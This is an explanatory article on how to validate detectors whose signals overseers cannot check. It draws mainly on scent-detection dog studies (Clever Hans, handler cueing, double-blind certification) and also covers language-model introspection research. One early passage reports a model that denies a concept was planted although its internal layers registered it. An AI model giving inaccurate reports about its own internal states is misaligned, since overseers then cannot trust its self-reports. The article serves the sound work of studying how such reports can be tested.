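# Validating AI claims of perceiving signals that human overseers cannot check

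## How a detector is judged when its overseers cannot perceive the signal

A detector is anything that reports whether a signal is present, such as a dog, an instrument, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) or a language model. The people who rely on a detector can usually check it with their own senses. Someone who doubts a smoke alarm, for example, can look for the fire. But some detectors report signals that no human overseer can see, hear or smell, so judging them depends entirely on how well the test is designed. Researchers who work with scent-detection dogs have faced this problem longest. They took much of their vocabulary from medical testing, and the same terms fit AI systems fairly well.

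### Three examples

Becher, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, trained eight dogs to find a can of TNT in a row of six boxes. At room temperature the can gave off about 0.4 micrograms of TNT an hour. Dogs have roughly 800 working odour-receptor genes, compared with about 400 in humans, and can detect some substances at parts per trillion. The dogs were trained to alert, or report that the signal was present, by sitting down in front of a box. Nobody in the room could check by smell whether an alert was right.

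Anyone can hear a recorded cough, but people cannot hear whether it comes from an infected person. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) fitted classifiers to recordings of coughs, speech and other respiratory sounds from 67,842 people in Britain, of whom 23,514 had tested positive for COVID-19. Doctors listening to the recordings would be a poor check on such a classifier. In *The description of cough sounds by healthcare professionals*, Smith, Ashurst and colleagues (2006) played nine cough sequences to 53 doctors, nurses and other staff at two specialist chest centres. The listeners correctly identified the patient's sex 93% of the time and the presence or absence of mucus 76% of the time, but they chose the right diagnosis from a list in only 34% of cases, which is better than chance but not accurate enough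 to justify overruling a classifier.

The third detector is a language model that reports on its own activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a pattern representing a known concept to the activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best models in the study noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Engineers can record every activation, so this signal is accessible to them in a way that an odour is not. But the recording does not show whether the model's report came from its internal state or from training text in which people describe their inner lives. Lindsey starts from the premise that conversation alone cannot distinguish the two.

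### Why a confident or detailed report is no substitute

When overseers cannot check a signal themselves, a detector's confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy. *We're not very good at identifying illness from sounds of coughs* (Reynolds, 2020) describes experiments in which Nicholas Michalak and colleagues asked 148 people to classify 20 coughs and sneezes as infectious or harmless. They were right 45% of the time, no better than chance, and the more certain participants were less accurate. In a second group of 146 people, accuracy was 42%, and the more certain participants were again less accurate.

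The detail in a model's report is also an unreliable guide to what it detected. One of Lindsey's models described a planted "all caps" pattern as "overly intense". The experimenter can verify that the model detected something and named roughly the right concept, but any further description may be embellishment. A denial doesn't prove that the model detected nothing, either. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied by default that anyone had planted a concept, even though its internal layers showed clear signs that it had registered one.

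Consistency is only slightly better evidence that a detector perceives the right signal. In *Non-invasive multiple cancer screening using trained detection canines and artificial intelligence* (2024), Half, Ovcharenko and colleagues had their dogs test 305 breath samples twice, and the two verdicts matched for 290 of them. But a detector that had learned to recognise the smell of a particular clinic would be just as consistent. Agreement between human observers can also come from a shared error. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* (Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, cites work on the scoring of animal behaviour in which observers agreed most when they were most biased, because they shared the same false expectation.

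A detector often has a handler, the person who works it and reports its output. *Explosive detection canines in the field* (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025) points out that with dogs, the handler's call counts in practice. A test of a working dog therefore tests the dog and handler together. The dog can respond correctly and the handler can misread it. Many handlers also act on a "change of behaviour", a shift in the dog's manner before the trained sit, and observers see such a shift more readily when they know where the target is.

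### Four outcomes, and the rates that come from them

Scoring a detector requires ground truth, a record of whether the signal was present that is established independently of the detector. The evaluator, who may be a person or an automatic procedure, runs the test and compares the detector's report on each trial with the ground truth. If the signal was present, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If the signal was absent, an alert is a false alert and silence is a correct rejection.

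Sensitivity is the share of present signals that the detector catches, calculated as hits divided by hits plus misses. Specificity is the share of cases without a signal in which the detector correctly gives no alert, calculated as correct rejections divided by correct rejections plus false alerts. Neither measure is enough on its own, since a dog that alerted at every box would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. The American certification standard that Karpinsky and colleagues examined therefore requires explosives dogs to achieve both at least 90% correct alerts and a false-alert rate under 10%.

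Measuring specificity also requires counting the times the detector correctly did not alert. When a dog searches a line of boxes, the evaluator can count every empty box it sniffed and left. But in a free search of a building, the dog could falsely alert to an unlimited number of things, so, as Lazarowski and colleagues explain, nobody can compute a true false-alert rate. Blank trials, in which the signal is absent and every alert is therefore false, help by catching a detector (or handler) that has learned there is always something to find.

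Classifiers usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and increases specificity. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

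### How common the signal is

A person facing an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right, which none of these rates measures. That probability is the predictive value, calculated as hits divided by all alerts. People often confuse it with sensitivity. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test that comes back positive for about 86% of men with prostate cancer. People may naturally but wrongly conclude from this figure that a man who tests positive almost certainly has cancer.

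The breath study by Half and colleagues provides realistic numbers. Software analysed the dogs' behaviour and combined the results from several animals. For the four cancers the dogs were trained to detect, sensitivity was 93.9% and specificity was 94.3%. Of the 1,386 participants, 24.4% had some kind of cancer, a high share because the researchers recruited people who were having biopsies. We can round these figures to 94%, 94% and 24% and apply them to 10,000 people, then apply the same test to 10,000 people of whom 1% have cancer.

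| Of 10,000 people | 24% have cancer | 1% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 2,400 | 100 |
| Hits (94% of those) | 2,256 | 94 |
| Misses | 144 | 6 |
| Signal absent | 7,600 | 9,900 |
| Correct rejections (94% of those) | 7,144 | 9,306 |
| False alerts | 456 | 594 |
| All alerts | 2,712 | 688 |
| Predictive value | 2,256 / 2,712 = 83% | 94 / 688 = 14% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. What changed is that 9,900 healthy people, at a 6% error rate, produce more false alerts than 100 sick people can produce hits. In general, with prevalence meaning the share of cases in which the signal is present:

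predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

An alert in the second column is still informative, since it raises the chance of cancer from 1% to 14%. That may well justify a scan, but it would not justify treatment. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides the problem because it is 94% in both columns. A detector that never alerted would score 99% in the second.

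If anything, the 14% is too high, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* states the usual rule that neither changes with prevalence as long as settings and populations are similar, but often they are not. Coppock and colleagues found that their classifiers did worse as more of the uninfected people had symptoms. Half and colleagues excluded participants with benign tumours, who might have triggered false alerts and would be present in any real screening programme.

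### Three ways a test goes wrong

All of this arithmetic takes the counts at face value. The counts can be wrong in ways that no larger sample will fix.

One problem is evaluator leakage, in which information about the right answer reaches the detector or its handler from the people or materials of the test. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by reading its questioners. Dogs are also good at reading people, and it may be enough for an observer to go quiet as the dog nears the target, or for a handler to hurry past an area he believes is empty. In a single-blind test, the handler does not know the answer but the evaluator does, and the evaluator is usually present. Karpinsky and colleagues ran single-blind trials and concede that the assessors may have given hints without meaning to. In a double-blind test, no one present knows the answer. NIST's *Double-Blind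 Assessment/Double-Blind Testing*, an entry in the American standards agency's forensic lexicon, specifies that they also do not know whether there is any target to find.

Double-blind tests are less common with dogs, partly because a dog needs its reward promptly and nobody in the room knows whether it has earned one. Becher and colleagues used software to get around this problem. An operator in another office watched by video and typed in the number of the box the dog had chosen, and the software signalled with a green or red light whether the handler should reward it. The handlers kept their backs turned until the light came on. The test still fell short of NIST's definition, because every scored run contained exactly one target, so a handler who knew the design knew there was something to find.

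Blinding does not remove a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the test but is not the claimed signal, because the cue is in the samples themselves. Lazarowski and colleagues mention dogs trained on traces of an explosive that turned out to be detecting plasticiser from the pipettes used to prepare the samples. Dogs can also memorise individual samples. Elliker and colleagues (2014), in *Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection dogs*, reported that two dogs that had learned to pick out prostate cancer in urine did no better than chance on unfamiliar samples. Coppock and colleagues got their best results from recordings of a spoken sentence rather than coughs, but the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.62 when they compared infected and uninfected people matched for age, sex and symptoms. The usual defence is the matched blank, a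 sample that lacks the signal but is otherwise as similar to the positive one as possible, including the container and the gloves used to handle it. Becher's team touched all six boxes before a run so that human scent would not mark the one they had just loaded.

The remaining source of error is the answer key. In Becher's trials, several dogs repeatedly alerted, without reward, to boxes that were supposed to be clean. Swabs and chemical analysis then found low-microgram amounts of TNT on the boxes, from contamination nobody had known about. The team excluded 44 of 1,253 runs for this reason. If it had trusted the key, it would have scored correct alerts as false. But if evaluators can blame any awkward alert on contamination, no detector can fail the test. Becher's account is credible because the chemical analysis detected TNT independently of the dogs, although the team scrutinized boxes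 that drew repeated alerts more closely than the others.

In medicine, a detector is judged against a reference standard, the accepted test or record that serves as ground truth, which may itself be wrong. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that analysts treat the standard as fully accurate, so every disagreement counts against the new test. If 100 people have a disease and the standard finds only 90 of them, a perfect detector alerts to all 100 and the study records ten false alerts. If the detector instead misses the same ten people as the standard, it catches all 90 known cases, and the study reports a sensitivity of 100% when the true figure is 90%. Errors in the standard can therefore make a detector look worse or better than it is, and agreement with the standard cannot show that a detector is more accurate than the standard.

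### Where ground truth can still come from

If nobody can perceive the signal, evaluators need another way to know where the target is. The most direct way is to have someone hide it. In a test of TNT detection, for example, the evaluator knows where the TNT is because a colleague put it there and recorded the position. Contamination aside, this method gives more reliable answers than any other, but only about targets hidden for a test, in known amounts and familiar packaging.

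Researchers cannot plant a tumour in a volunteer, so medical studies rely on an independent diagnosis. This comes from a biopsy or standard screening for the breath samples, and from a PCR test, which looks for the virus's genetic material, for the coughs. The signal is then real, but the diagnosis can be wrong, and the sample consists of whoever happened to get diagnosed.

Another approach is to remove or plant the signal, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the alerts change accordingly. If they continue after the signal is removed, something else is causing them. Lindsey planted signals by injecting concepts into a model, and used trials without injection as controls. This approach is the best protection against spurious cues, provided that the intervention changes only the signal. But it can be artificial, and Lindsey acknowledges that injection puts a model in a situation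 unlike any it encounters in training or use.

The last method is to wait and see whether the detector was right. A cancer reported by a test may become apparent within a year or two, and Half and colleagues cite a trial of a blood test in which the comparison group counted as cancer-free only after a year of follow-up. Waiting suits detectors already in service, where no one has hidden anything and no better test exists. It is slow, though, and if an alert leads to treatment, the treatment can change the outcome that would have shown whether the alert was correct. Someone must also follow up the people who received no alert, or the detector's misses won't be counted.

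## Experiments that change what the handler believes

A test with hidden targets measures how often a dog and its handler are right, but it doesn't show which of them supplied the answer. A handler who knows or guesses where the target is may unintentionally steer the dog. To find out, experimenters change what the handler knows or believes, keep everything else the same, and see whether the dog's alerts change.

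### Clever Hans

The best-known case comes from Berlin, where Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had taught his horse Hans to answer arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. In September 1904, thirteen men, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager named Busch, watched Hans perform and reported finding no trickery. Stumpf explains in his introduction to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) that they had asked the narrow question of whether anyone was helping the horse on purpose. They also ruled out unintentional signals, but only the kinds that animal trainers already used. Much of the public concluded that a commission of experts had declared that Hans could think.

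The evidence against fraud was fairly good. A zoologist named Schillings, who had arrived as a sceptic and had no reason to deceive anyone, got correct answers while von Osten was away. The evidence against unintentional signals was much weaker, because it was only that Busch, a circus manager, had not seen any. Stumpf admits to a similar error. He thought any signal might be a faint nasal whisper, because he could not believe that a horse would notice movements that Busch missed.

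Later that month Schillings and Oskar Pfungst, a colleague of Stumpf's, began asking Hans questions whose answers nobody present knew. After seeing the results, Schillings stopped believing that Hans could reason. Pfungst then systematically compared how Hans did when the questioners knew the answer and when they didn't. In one test, which Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes from his book, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear and then asked for the sum, so only Hans had heard both numbers. Pfungst counted 3 correct answers in 31 trials of this kind, and 29 in 31 when the questioners knew the sum.

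Pfungst also put large blinders on Hans, who did badly whenever he could not see the questioner. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives the often-quoted figures of 89% correct against 6%. The article attributes the drop to von Osten not knowing the answers, but the figures appear to come from the blinder trials, which varied whether Hans could see the questioner. The trials in which the questioner did not know the answer showed that Hans was getting his answers from the questioner, and the blinder trials showed that he got them by sight.

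Questioners cued Hans without knowing it. They leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then raised their heads a little when the taps reached the number they expected, and Hans stopped. Knowing about the cue did not help much. Schillings told many later visitors which movements to look for, and Stumpf writes that they kept coming back to report that there were none. *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection*, an article in a journal for animal trainers, adds that Pfungst himself could not suppress the movement. So an evaluator who promises to be careful, or who watched closely and saw no cueing, has not shown that there was none.

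### False beliefs about where the scent is

Hans's questioners usually knew the right answer, so following their cues made him seem intelligent. A police dog's handler more often has only a suspicion, which may be wrong. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) gave handlers a false belief and recorded where the alerts occurred.

Researchers at UC Davis recruited 18 dog teams from law-enforcement agencies, all certified to find drugs, explosives or both. The dogs had two to seven years of experience, and some handlers had as many as 18 (UC Davis, 2011). The teams searched a church that none of them had visited before, chosen because it was unlikely ever to have held drugs or explosives. The researchers told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three target scents, and that in two of the rooms a piece of red paper would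 mark where a scent was. None of the rooms contained a target scent, so every alert was false.

Each team searched each room twice, for five minutes at a time, and different teams took the rooms in different orders. When a handler called an alert, an observer who did not know what the researchers had put in the room wrote down the location. Two of the rooms contained hidden sausages and tennis balls as decoys, to attract the dogs to a spot that the handlers had no reason to suspect.

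The 18 teams made 144 searches and called 225 alerts. *False Alerts* (Erowid, 2011) reports that 123 searches had at least one alert and 21 had none. One team seems to have made no alerts, which would account for eight of those 21. The other 17 teams would then have alerted in 123 of their 136 searches, or about 90%.

The average number of alerts did not differ between the four conditions, but their locations did. Mind Hacks' *Sniffing out the unconscious* (2011) repeats counts from *The Economist* for the marked and baited spots. Eighteen teams searched each room twice, so there were 36 chances to alert at each spot.

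| Room | What was at the spot | Did the handler suspect the spot? | Alerts there, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No spot prepared | No | Not applicable |
| Paper only | Red paper | Yes | 32 |
| Decoy only | Hidden food and toy | No | 17 |
| Paper and decoy | Red paper, hidden food and toy | Yes | 30 |

The paper marker had no target odour. It affected the results through what the handlers believed about it, so the 32 alerts in the second row are hard to explain unless most of them began with the handler. The 17 alerts at unmarked decoys probably began with the dog, since nobody had told the handlers where the decoys were. Hiding food and a toy under the paper did not increase its effect.

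The study's strong result is about where handlers reported alerts. The paper markers did not increase the total number of alerts, but handlers already expected to find something in every room, including the unmarked ones, and the paper marked a particular place to find it. Somewhat more searches ended without any alert in the unmarked rooms, so the paper may have had a small effect on whether teams alerted at all. The study cannot show how many of the 225 alerts came from the general expectation, because no handler searched a room believing that it was empty.

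### Three routes to a false alert

A handler's belief can produce a false alert by leading the handler to cue the dog, misread it, or call an alert regardless of what it does. These causes look the same on a score sheet.

Handlers can cue their dogs, as Hans's questioners cued him. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) lists behaviors that Papet saw in handlers while he was training and testing dog teams for homeland security work. Handlers slowed down or stopped, stared at a likely hiding place, went back to a spot the dog had already sniffed, tightened the leash, or reached for the reward too early. A dog that has earned thousands of rewards beside the same person has had many chances to learn what these behaviors mean.

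Dogs sometimes follow a person's cue against the evidence of their own senses. Dog Law Reporter's *Pointing gestures and false alerts* (2013) describes a Hungarian experiment from 2003 in which dogs could smell strong food in one bowl while a person pointed at an empty one. The dogs went to the empty bowl in 79% of cases. In a later German experiment, dogs that had watched someone put the food in a cup followed a misleading pointing gesture only about 30% of the time. This suggests that dogs disregard what they smell more readily than what they see, which is worrying for scent work. However, all the dogs in the German experiment were pets, and pointing is a much more obvious signal than a tighter leash. Training might make a detection dog more resistant to such signals, or it might make the dog more dependent on its handler, since trainers often point to show a dog where to sniff.

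Even without cueing the dog, a handler who expects a target can mistake its lingering over something interesting, such as a hidden sausage, for an alert. The risk is greatest when the handler doesn't wait for the trained response. Ensminger and Papet describe a Nebraska case in which a state trooper testified that his dog had alerted to a car by sniffing more intensely. The dog was trained to scratch when it located the source of an odour, but it had not scratched. The trooper conceded that perhaps only someone familiar with the dog would have recognised the change. The court refused to accept an alert that no one else could observe, and threw out the evidence.

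Finally, a handler may call an alert with no basis in the dog's behaviour. Some may do so dishonestly, as in another case that Ensminger and Papet cite, where a dog was said to have alerted to a suspect's luggage though no dog had sniffed it. An honest handler may also do so after being told where the target is. A handler in the church who saw the red paper had reason to expect a target there, and a hesitant dog might not have changed his mind. First Nerve (2011) notes that Lit and colleagues considered this explanation and dismissed it in favour of cueing. But they did not film the searches, so nobody can check whether the dogs alerted.

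Cueing and misreading need different remedies. In the TNT trials by Becher and colleagues, the handlers turned their backs, which made cueing harder. This would not have prevented misreading if the handlers had still had to interpret the dog's behavior, but that was done by the operator in the other office, who did not know the location either. Requiring a trained response that an independent observer can see protects against misreading and invented alerts, but not against cueing, because a cued dog may sit down in front of the wrong box just as it was trained to.

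None of the three routes implies that the dog has a poor sense of smell. When the study came out, Lit said that the findings did not take away from the teams' ability to do the job. But a court or a bomb squad relies on the team's report, and Ensminger and Papet point out that an alert produced by a handler's hunch adds no independent evidence to that hunch.

### Objections and reception

Ensminger and Papet's main technical objection is that the samples may have contaminated the rooms. To keep up the deception, an experimenter carried twelve half-ounce bags of marijuana and twelve of gunpowder into each room at the start of the day and briefly set them down by the door. The samples were triple-bagged, but six ounces of gunpowder is far more than the one to ten grams that many trainers use, so some odour could have lingered. The researchers ran no trials in rooms that the samples had never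 entered. The church also contained art supplies and a first-aid kit, and some dogs alerted to the kit.

Lit and colleagues replied that no dog had alerted around the door where the samples had stood, and that detection dogs look for the source of a scent rather than scattered traces. The second claim is doubtful, because dogs often follow scattered traces to reach a source. Even so, contamination better explains a false alert somewhere in the room than one at the red paper. Some handlers suggested that dogs were alerting where earlier dogs had left saliva. Saliva could have enlarged a cluster of alerts, but it doesn't explain why the clusters began at the paper. It also fits poorly with the wide range of other places where teams alerted.

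A more serious limit is that the experiment included no real targets, so it can't estimate sensitivity or test whether a false belief can override a real odour. A team that alerted at the paper might have walked past it if there had been cocaine in the cupboard opposite. Putting red paper in one place and a real target in another would test this, and would also show how many real targets handlers miss while attending to the wrong spot.

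Critics also objected that the researchers had lied to the handlers. Ensminger and Papet compare the set-up to telling a handler that police watched a man carry a pound of marijuana into a car and leave without it. The handler would expect an alert, and would think the dog had failed if there wasn't one. At an ordinary traffic stop, by contrast, the officer has only a suspicion. Ensminger and Papet conclude that courts should consider the study when deciding how much weight to give an alert, but should not use it to exclude alerts altogether.

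Some working handlers describe expectations much like those in the church. In NPR's *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs*, Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Washington State, said that the dogs mainly confirm what officers already suspect, and that officers get an alert about 99% of the time. He took this to mean that the officers already knew what was in the car. But the dogs would also alert this often if they were responding to the officers' suspicions, and the alerts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

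Trainers and handlers denounced the study, and Lit, who had once handled detection dogs, could not get their cooperation for further research. She told NPR that the study had been "a real career-ender". Cynthia Otto, who runs a working-dog centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that people felt duped. Lit had called for a replication with cameras to record what the handlers did, but it would have needed volunteers from the same community.

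There was at least one attempt at a rebuttal. K9 Nose Work Blog's *Is your K9 Nose Work dog working you* (2014) summarises a study that Roger Abrantes posted in 2012. The study reported that dogs indicated target scents regardless of their handlers' beliefs. According to the blog, false alerts rose when handlers held false beliefs, but not by a statistically significant amount. There may be no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one, so this is weak evidence against Lit's result.

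Attitudes have softened since. Fred Helfers, a retired police handler, designed a certification test in which nobody in the room knows where the drugs are and dice determine the hiding places. Sometimes the dice produce several searches in a row with nothing to find, and Helfers recalled new teams failing such a run because the handlers could not believe that the cars were empty. According to NPR, handlers have been reluctant to adopt the method because they dislike being told that they may be cueing their dogs without knowing it, and some don't believe that it is possible. Researchers now treat the handler's expectations as an established source of error, but when Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) surveyed American explosives-dog handlers for *Insights from the field*, they found that many knew little about the scientific research or national standards.

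### Telling handlers how many targets there are

*Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020) studied a milder and more realistic difference in what handlers knew, without deceiving anyone. The researchers recruited 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams, whose dogs search for birch oil in competitions. Each team searched three areas. The first two contained one target each, and the third contained only plastic gloves as a distraction. The researchers told about half of the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area had none. They told the others only that there were three areas to search.

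The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they called false alerts in the empty area. But sport teams without the information searched that area for 69 seconds longer than those with it, and their dogs looked back at the handler about three times as often. Among the professionals, the difference in search time was only seven seconds, which could easily be due to chance.

This result may not count against Lit and colleagues, because the experiment may not have changed what handlers believed. In a questionnaire after the searches, the two groups reported similar expectations of finding a target in the third area, probably because many teams had missed an earlier one. A handler who knows that there are two targets and has found only one has good reason to expect another. Only eight of the 20 informed sport handlers had found both and so could work out that the last area was empty.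 The professional groups were also small, with ten teams in each. Eight of the 20 professional teams gave false alerts, so an exact test would have found a significant difference only if those eight had split at least seven to one between the groups.

The overall rate of false alerts is more informative than the comparison. In the empty area, 40% of professional teams and 51% of sport teams called at least one alert. Nobody had lied to these handlers or marked a hiding place with paper, so deception cannot fully explain false alerts in empty rooms. Both rates are well below the 85% of searches with false alerts in the church, as expected if a strong false belief leads to more false alerts, but the dogs, rooms and instructions also differed.

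Some of these alerts may have started with the dogs. Two of the eight informed sport handlers who had found both targets still called an alert in the last area, although they knew enough by then to conclude that it was empty. In the first two areas, the sport dogs' false alerts came on average about 20 seconds later in a search than their correct ones. DeChant and colleagues suggest that a dog that has found nothing after the usual time may try an alert in the hope of a reward. Keeping the handler ignorant would not prevent this, but training the dog on many blank searches might.

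Unlike Lit's team, DeChant's also filmed the dogs. When a dog and handler failed to report a target, the researchers compared how long the dog had sniffed there with how long it had sniffed at a similar spot on the same path. Sport dogs had spent about three seconds longer at the target, and professional dogs nine and a half seconds longer. Handlers probably missed some of these targets because they failed to read the dog. But a handler who treated every long sniff as an alert would risk more false alerts, as the decoys in the church suggest.

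In a second experiment, 14 of the professional teams and all 39 sport teams made one search that the researchers called single-blind and one that they called double-blind. Accuracy was statistically similar in the two, but the two conditions differed little. The judge was in the room and knew where the target was both times. She watched the team in the single-blind search and faced a wall in the double-blind search. Neither search was double-blind under NIST's definition, because someone present knew the answer.

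Facing a wall removes most of the visual cues a judge could give, so the result is some evidence that being watched by this judge did not help the teams. It doesn't show that they would have done as well if nobody present had known the location. The judge could still hear the search and be heard, and the handlers knew that she had the answer. As DeChant and colleagues acknowledge, she was also a researcher who understood unintentional cueing and was trying to avoid it. A certifying official who has trained the dog, or whose agency needs it to pass, might give more cues. Each search also contained a target, as the instructions implied, so the comparison did not test what teams do when there is nothing to find.

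### The same design with people

In the early 1990s, psychologists used this kind of experiment to test facilitated communication, in which a facilitator supports the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak, often a person with autism, while that person types. Families saw fluent sentences from people whom doctors had considered severely intellectually disabled. Most facilitators were sincere, and many felt sure that the other person was guiding the movement. In effect, the person being supported was the detector and the facilitator was the handler, and readers had to trust that the words came from the person being supported.

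*An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz, 1993) tested 12 people from an autism programme with nine facilitators. The speaker saw a picture of a common object and was asked to name it. In some trials the facilitator could not see the picture. In others, the speaker and facilitator each saw a picture hidden from the other, and the two pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different. The speakers showed no unexpected ability to read or write. When the pictures differed, the typed answers tended to name the facilitator's picture.

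A similar test settled a case in which typed messages had accused a teenage girl's family of sexual abuse. Howard Shane, a speech pathologist, showed the girl a key and her facilitator, Janyce Boynton, a cup. The typed answer was "cup". Boynton had believed that the girl wrote the messages. She stopped using the method after seeing the results, and later campaigned against it.

Supporters of facilitated communication explained failed tests by saying that anxious people who struggle to find words may do badly when challenged to prove themselves. That might explain a wrong answer or a refusal to type, but not the correct name of a picture that only the facilitator had seen. Showing the two people different pictures is therefore more informative than simply keeping the facilitator ignorant, because experimenters can trace a wrong answer to the facilitator. The red paper in the church similarly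 gave the handlers a false answer that the experimenters would recognise if the handlers reported an alert there.

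## Blind certification tests of working detection dogs

Police forces and security firms use certification tests to decide which dog teams can work. An examiner can't use red paper to check every handler for cueing, so the test itself has to keep the answer from the team. American guidelines have not always required this. SWGDOG, the working group that wrote American recommendations for detection dogs between 2004 and 2014, included double-blind assessments in its *Substance Detector Dogs*. But its general guidelines, which NIST hosts, let a certifying body choose between a double-blind assessment and an odour recognition test, in which the dog checks a set of containers. A team could therefore be certified without ever searching in front of an evaluator who did not know the answer.

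### The steps of a double-blind test

The organiser first draws the number of hides (hidden targets) at random, which can be zero. If handlers know that every search contains exactly one target, they will stop once they find it and otherwise keep going until the dog alerts at something. In Pest Management Professional's *The benefits of randomized double blind testing for detector dogs*, a trainer of police, fire and pest-control dogs points out that monitors in traditional tests know the number and positions of the hides. Fred Helfers's dice method solves this problem and also stops handlers from learning an evaluator's habits.

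Whoever places the hides should write down the positions, seal the record and leave before the team arrives. *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula* tested a dog that finds vipers' winter dens, and kept anyone who knew the positions away from the search. This is harder when the target can't be moved. In *A case study comparing the detection ability of cadaver detection dogs*, three police dogs in New South Wales repeatedly searched the same grave sites. The handlers did not know where the remains were on the first trial, but the dogs' main trainer did, and watched from a distance to judge the alerts.

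The search area also needs distractors, which are other smelly objects the dog should ignore, and empty containers of the kind that hold the target. Handlers whom Sucher and colleagues interviewed found it hardest to train dogs to ignore gloves, tape and other packing materials, because these are present whenever the dog practises on a real explosive. Some handlers wanted a list of possible distractors in advance. A list would make preparation easier, but a dog that has learned to ignore the listed items may still alert to something else.

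Contamination can reveal a hide or make an empty spot smell like one. Karpinsky and colleagues weighed out one explosive at a time, wiped the surface with alcohol before the next, and stored the distractors and blanks separately. But they left the targets in place while one team after another searched, and some handlers worried that earlier dogs had left traces. Such traces could distract a dog, or lead it to the target if earlier dogs had lingered there. In *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* (2026), Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues wiped the tops of their line-up boxes between teams and changed the order each time. A dog could also pass by remembering particular samples, and SWGDOG's general guidelines advise against testing a team with its everyday training samples.

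Finally, the handler names a location or declares the area clear, and someone records the call before anyone looks up the answer. In the trials by Karpinsky and colleagues, the evaluators told the team after each alert whether it was right, and the search then continued. A handler told that an alert was wrong learns something about where the target is. In *Canine detection for biodiversity protection*, a double-blind certification of dogs that find trafficked wildlife, the evaluators instead inspected the spot after an alert to find out whether it was right.

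### Rewarding the dog

Many trainers object to double-blind work because they can't reward the dog on time, which Lazarowski and colleagues give as a reason working teams often prefer single-blind tests. In *The Double Blind Training Trap*, Weiman (2026) argues that a trainer who doesn't know where the target is can't tell whether the dog missed it, or whether the dog, the handler or the surroundings were to blame, and can't correct a mistake in time. He calls this "shared ignorance".

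However, Weiman objects only to double-blind training and accepts double-blind testing. A certification test takes up a small part of a dog's year, and a dog on duty already works without reliable rewards, because when it alerts to a suitcase at an airport, its handler doesn't yet know whether the alert is correct.

Researchers have also found ways to reward dogs during double-blind tests. Becher and colleagues used a light to show the handler whether the dog's choice was right, once the operator had entered that choice. *Exploring canine's olfactive threshold in artificial urine for medical detection* describes a simpler method. The dogs always received a reward in double-blind line-ups, and between these the researchers ran single-blind line-ups in which they rewarded only correct choices.

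Rewarding every alert does little harm if the dog is usually right. But in a search with nothing to find, every alert is false, and a reward would teach the dog to give the false alerts that blank trials are meant to detect. A test with blanks therefore needs something like Becher's light, or no reward until someone has checked the spot. The light also weakens Weiman's claim that double-blind training is impossible, although few police units could provide a camera and an operator for everyday practice. In its *Canine detection guidance notes*, the NPSA, the British government's protective security authority, recommends the double-blind technique for both training and testing.

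### Drug dogs under both kinds of test

*Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing* (Quigley-McBride, Prada-Tiedemann and Helfers, 2026) is the largest comparison of the two methods. It covers annual certification trials for drug dogs from 2012 to 2017, in which 133 teams made 667 first attempts and 132 second attempts.

| Search | Pass rate, single-blind | Pass rate, double-blind |
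|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 94% | 72% |
| Luggage | 100% | 88% |

The share of vehicle searches that teams failed rose from 6% to 28% in blind tests. Part of the rise is probably because handlers had been reading the evaluators' cues. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour analysts, takes the rise as proof of this, but the pass rates can't prove it because the tests may also have differed in other ways.

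In the double-blind searches, for example, the handlers did not know how many targets there were. If they knew the number in the single-blind searches, or could guess it from earlier years, they had an advantage unrelated to the evaluator's behaviour. Helfers co-wrote the paper, and if the double-blind searches used his dice, some of them contained no drugs. A handler who expects to find something may fail such a search whatever the evaluator knows. The hides in the double-blind searches may also have been harder, or those searches may have come later in the day, when the dogs were tired. Twenty handlers who answered a follow-up survey generally approved of double-blind trials but considered them more difficult.

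To measure leakage from the evaluator alone, researchers would have to randomize whether the evaluator knows the answer and keep the hides, the order and the handler's instructions the same. It would also help to count false alerts and missed targets separately, because a false alert in an empty car suggests that the handler expected drugs, whereas a missed target suggests that evaluators who knew the answer had been helping teams find it.

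DeChant and colleagues found no such gap in their smaller experiment, but their judge knew the answer in both conditions, so the results conflict less than they seem to. The experiment also had only 14 professional teams, so a fall in the pass rate from 94% to 72% would mean about four failures instead of one, which could easily be due to chance.

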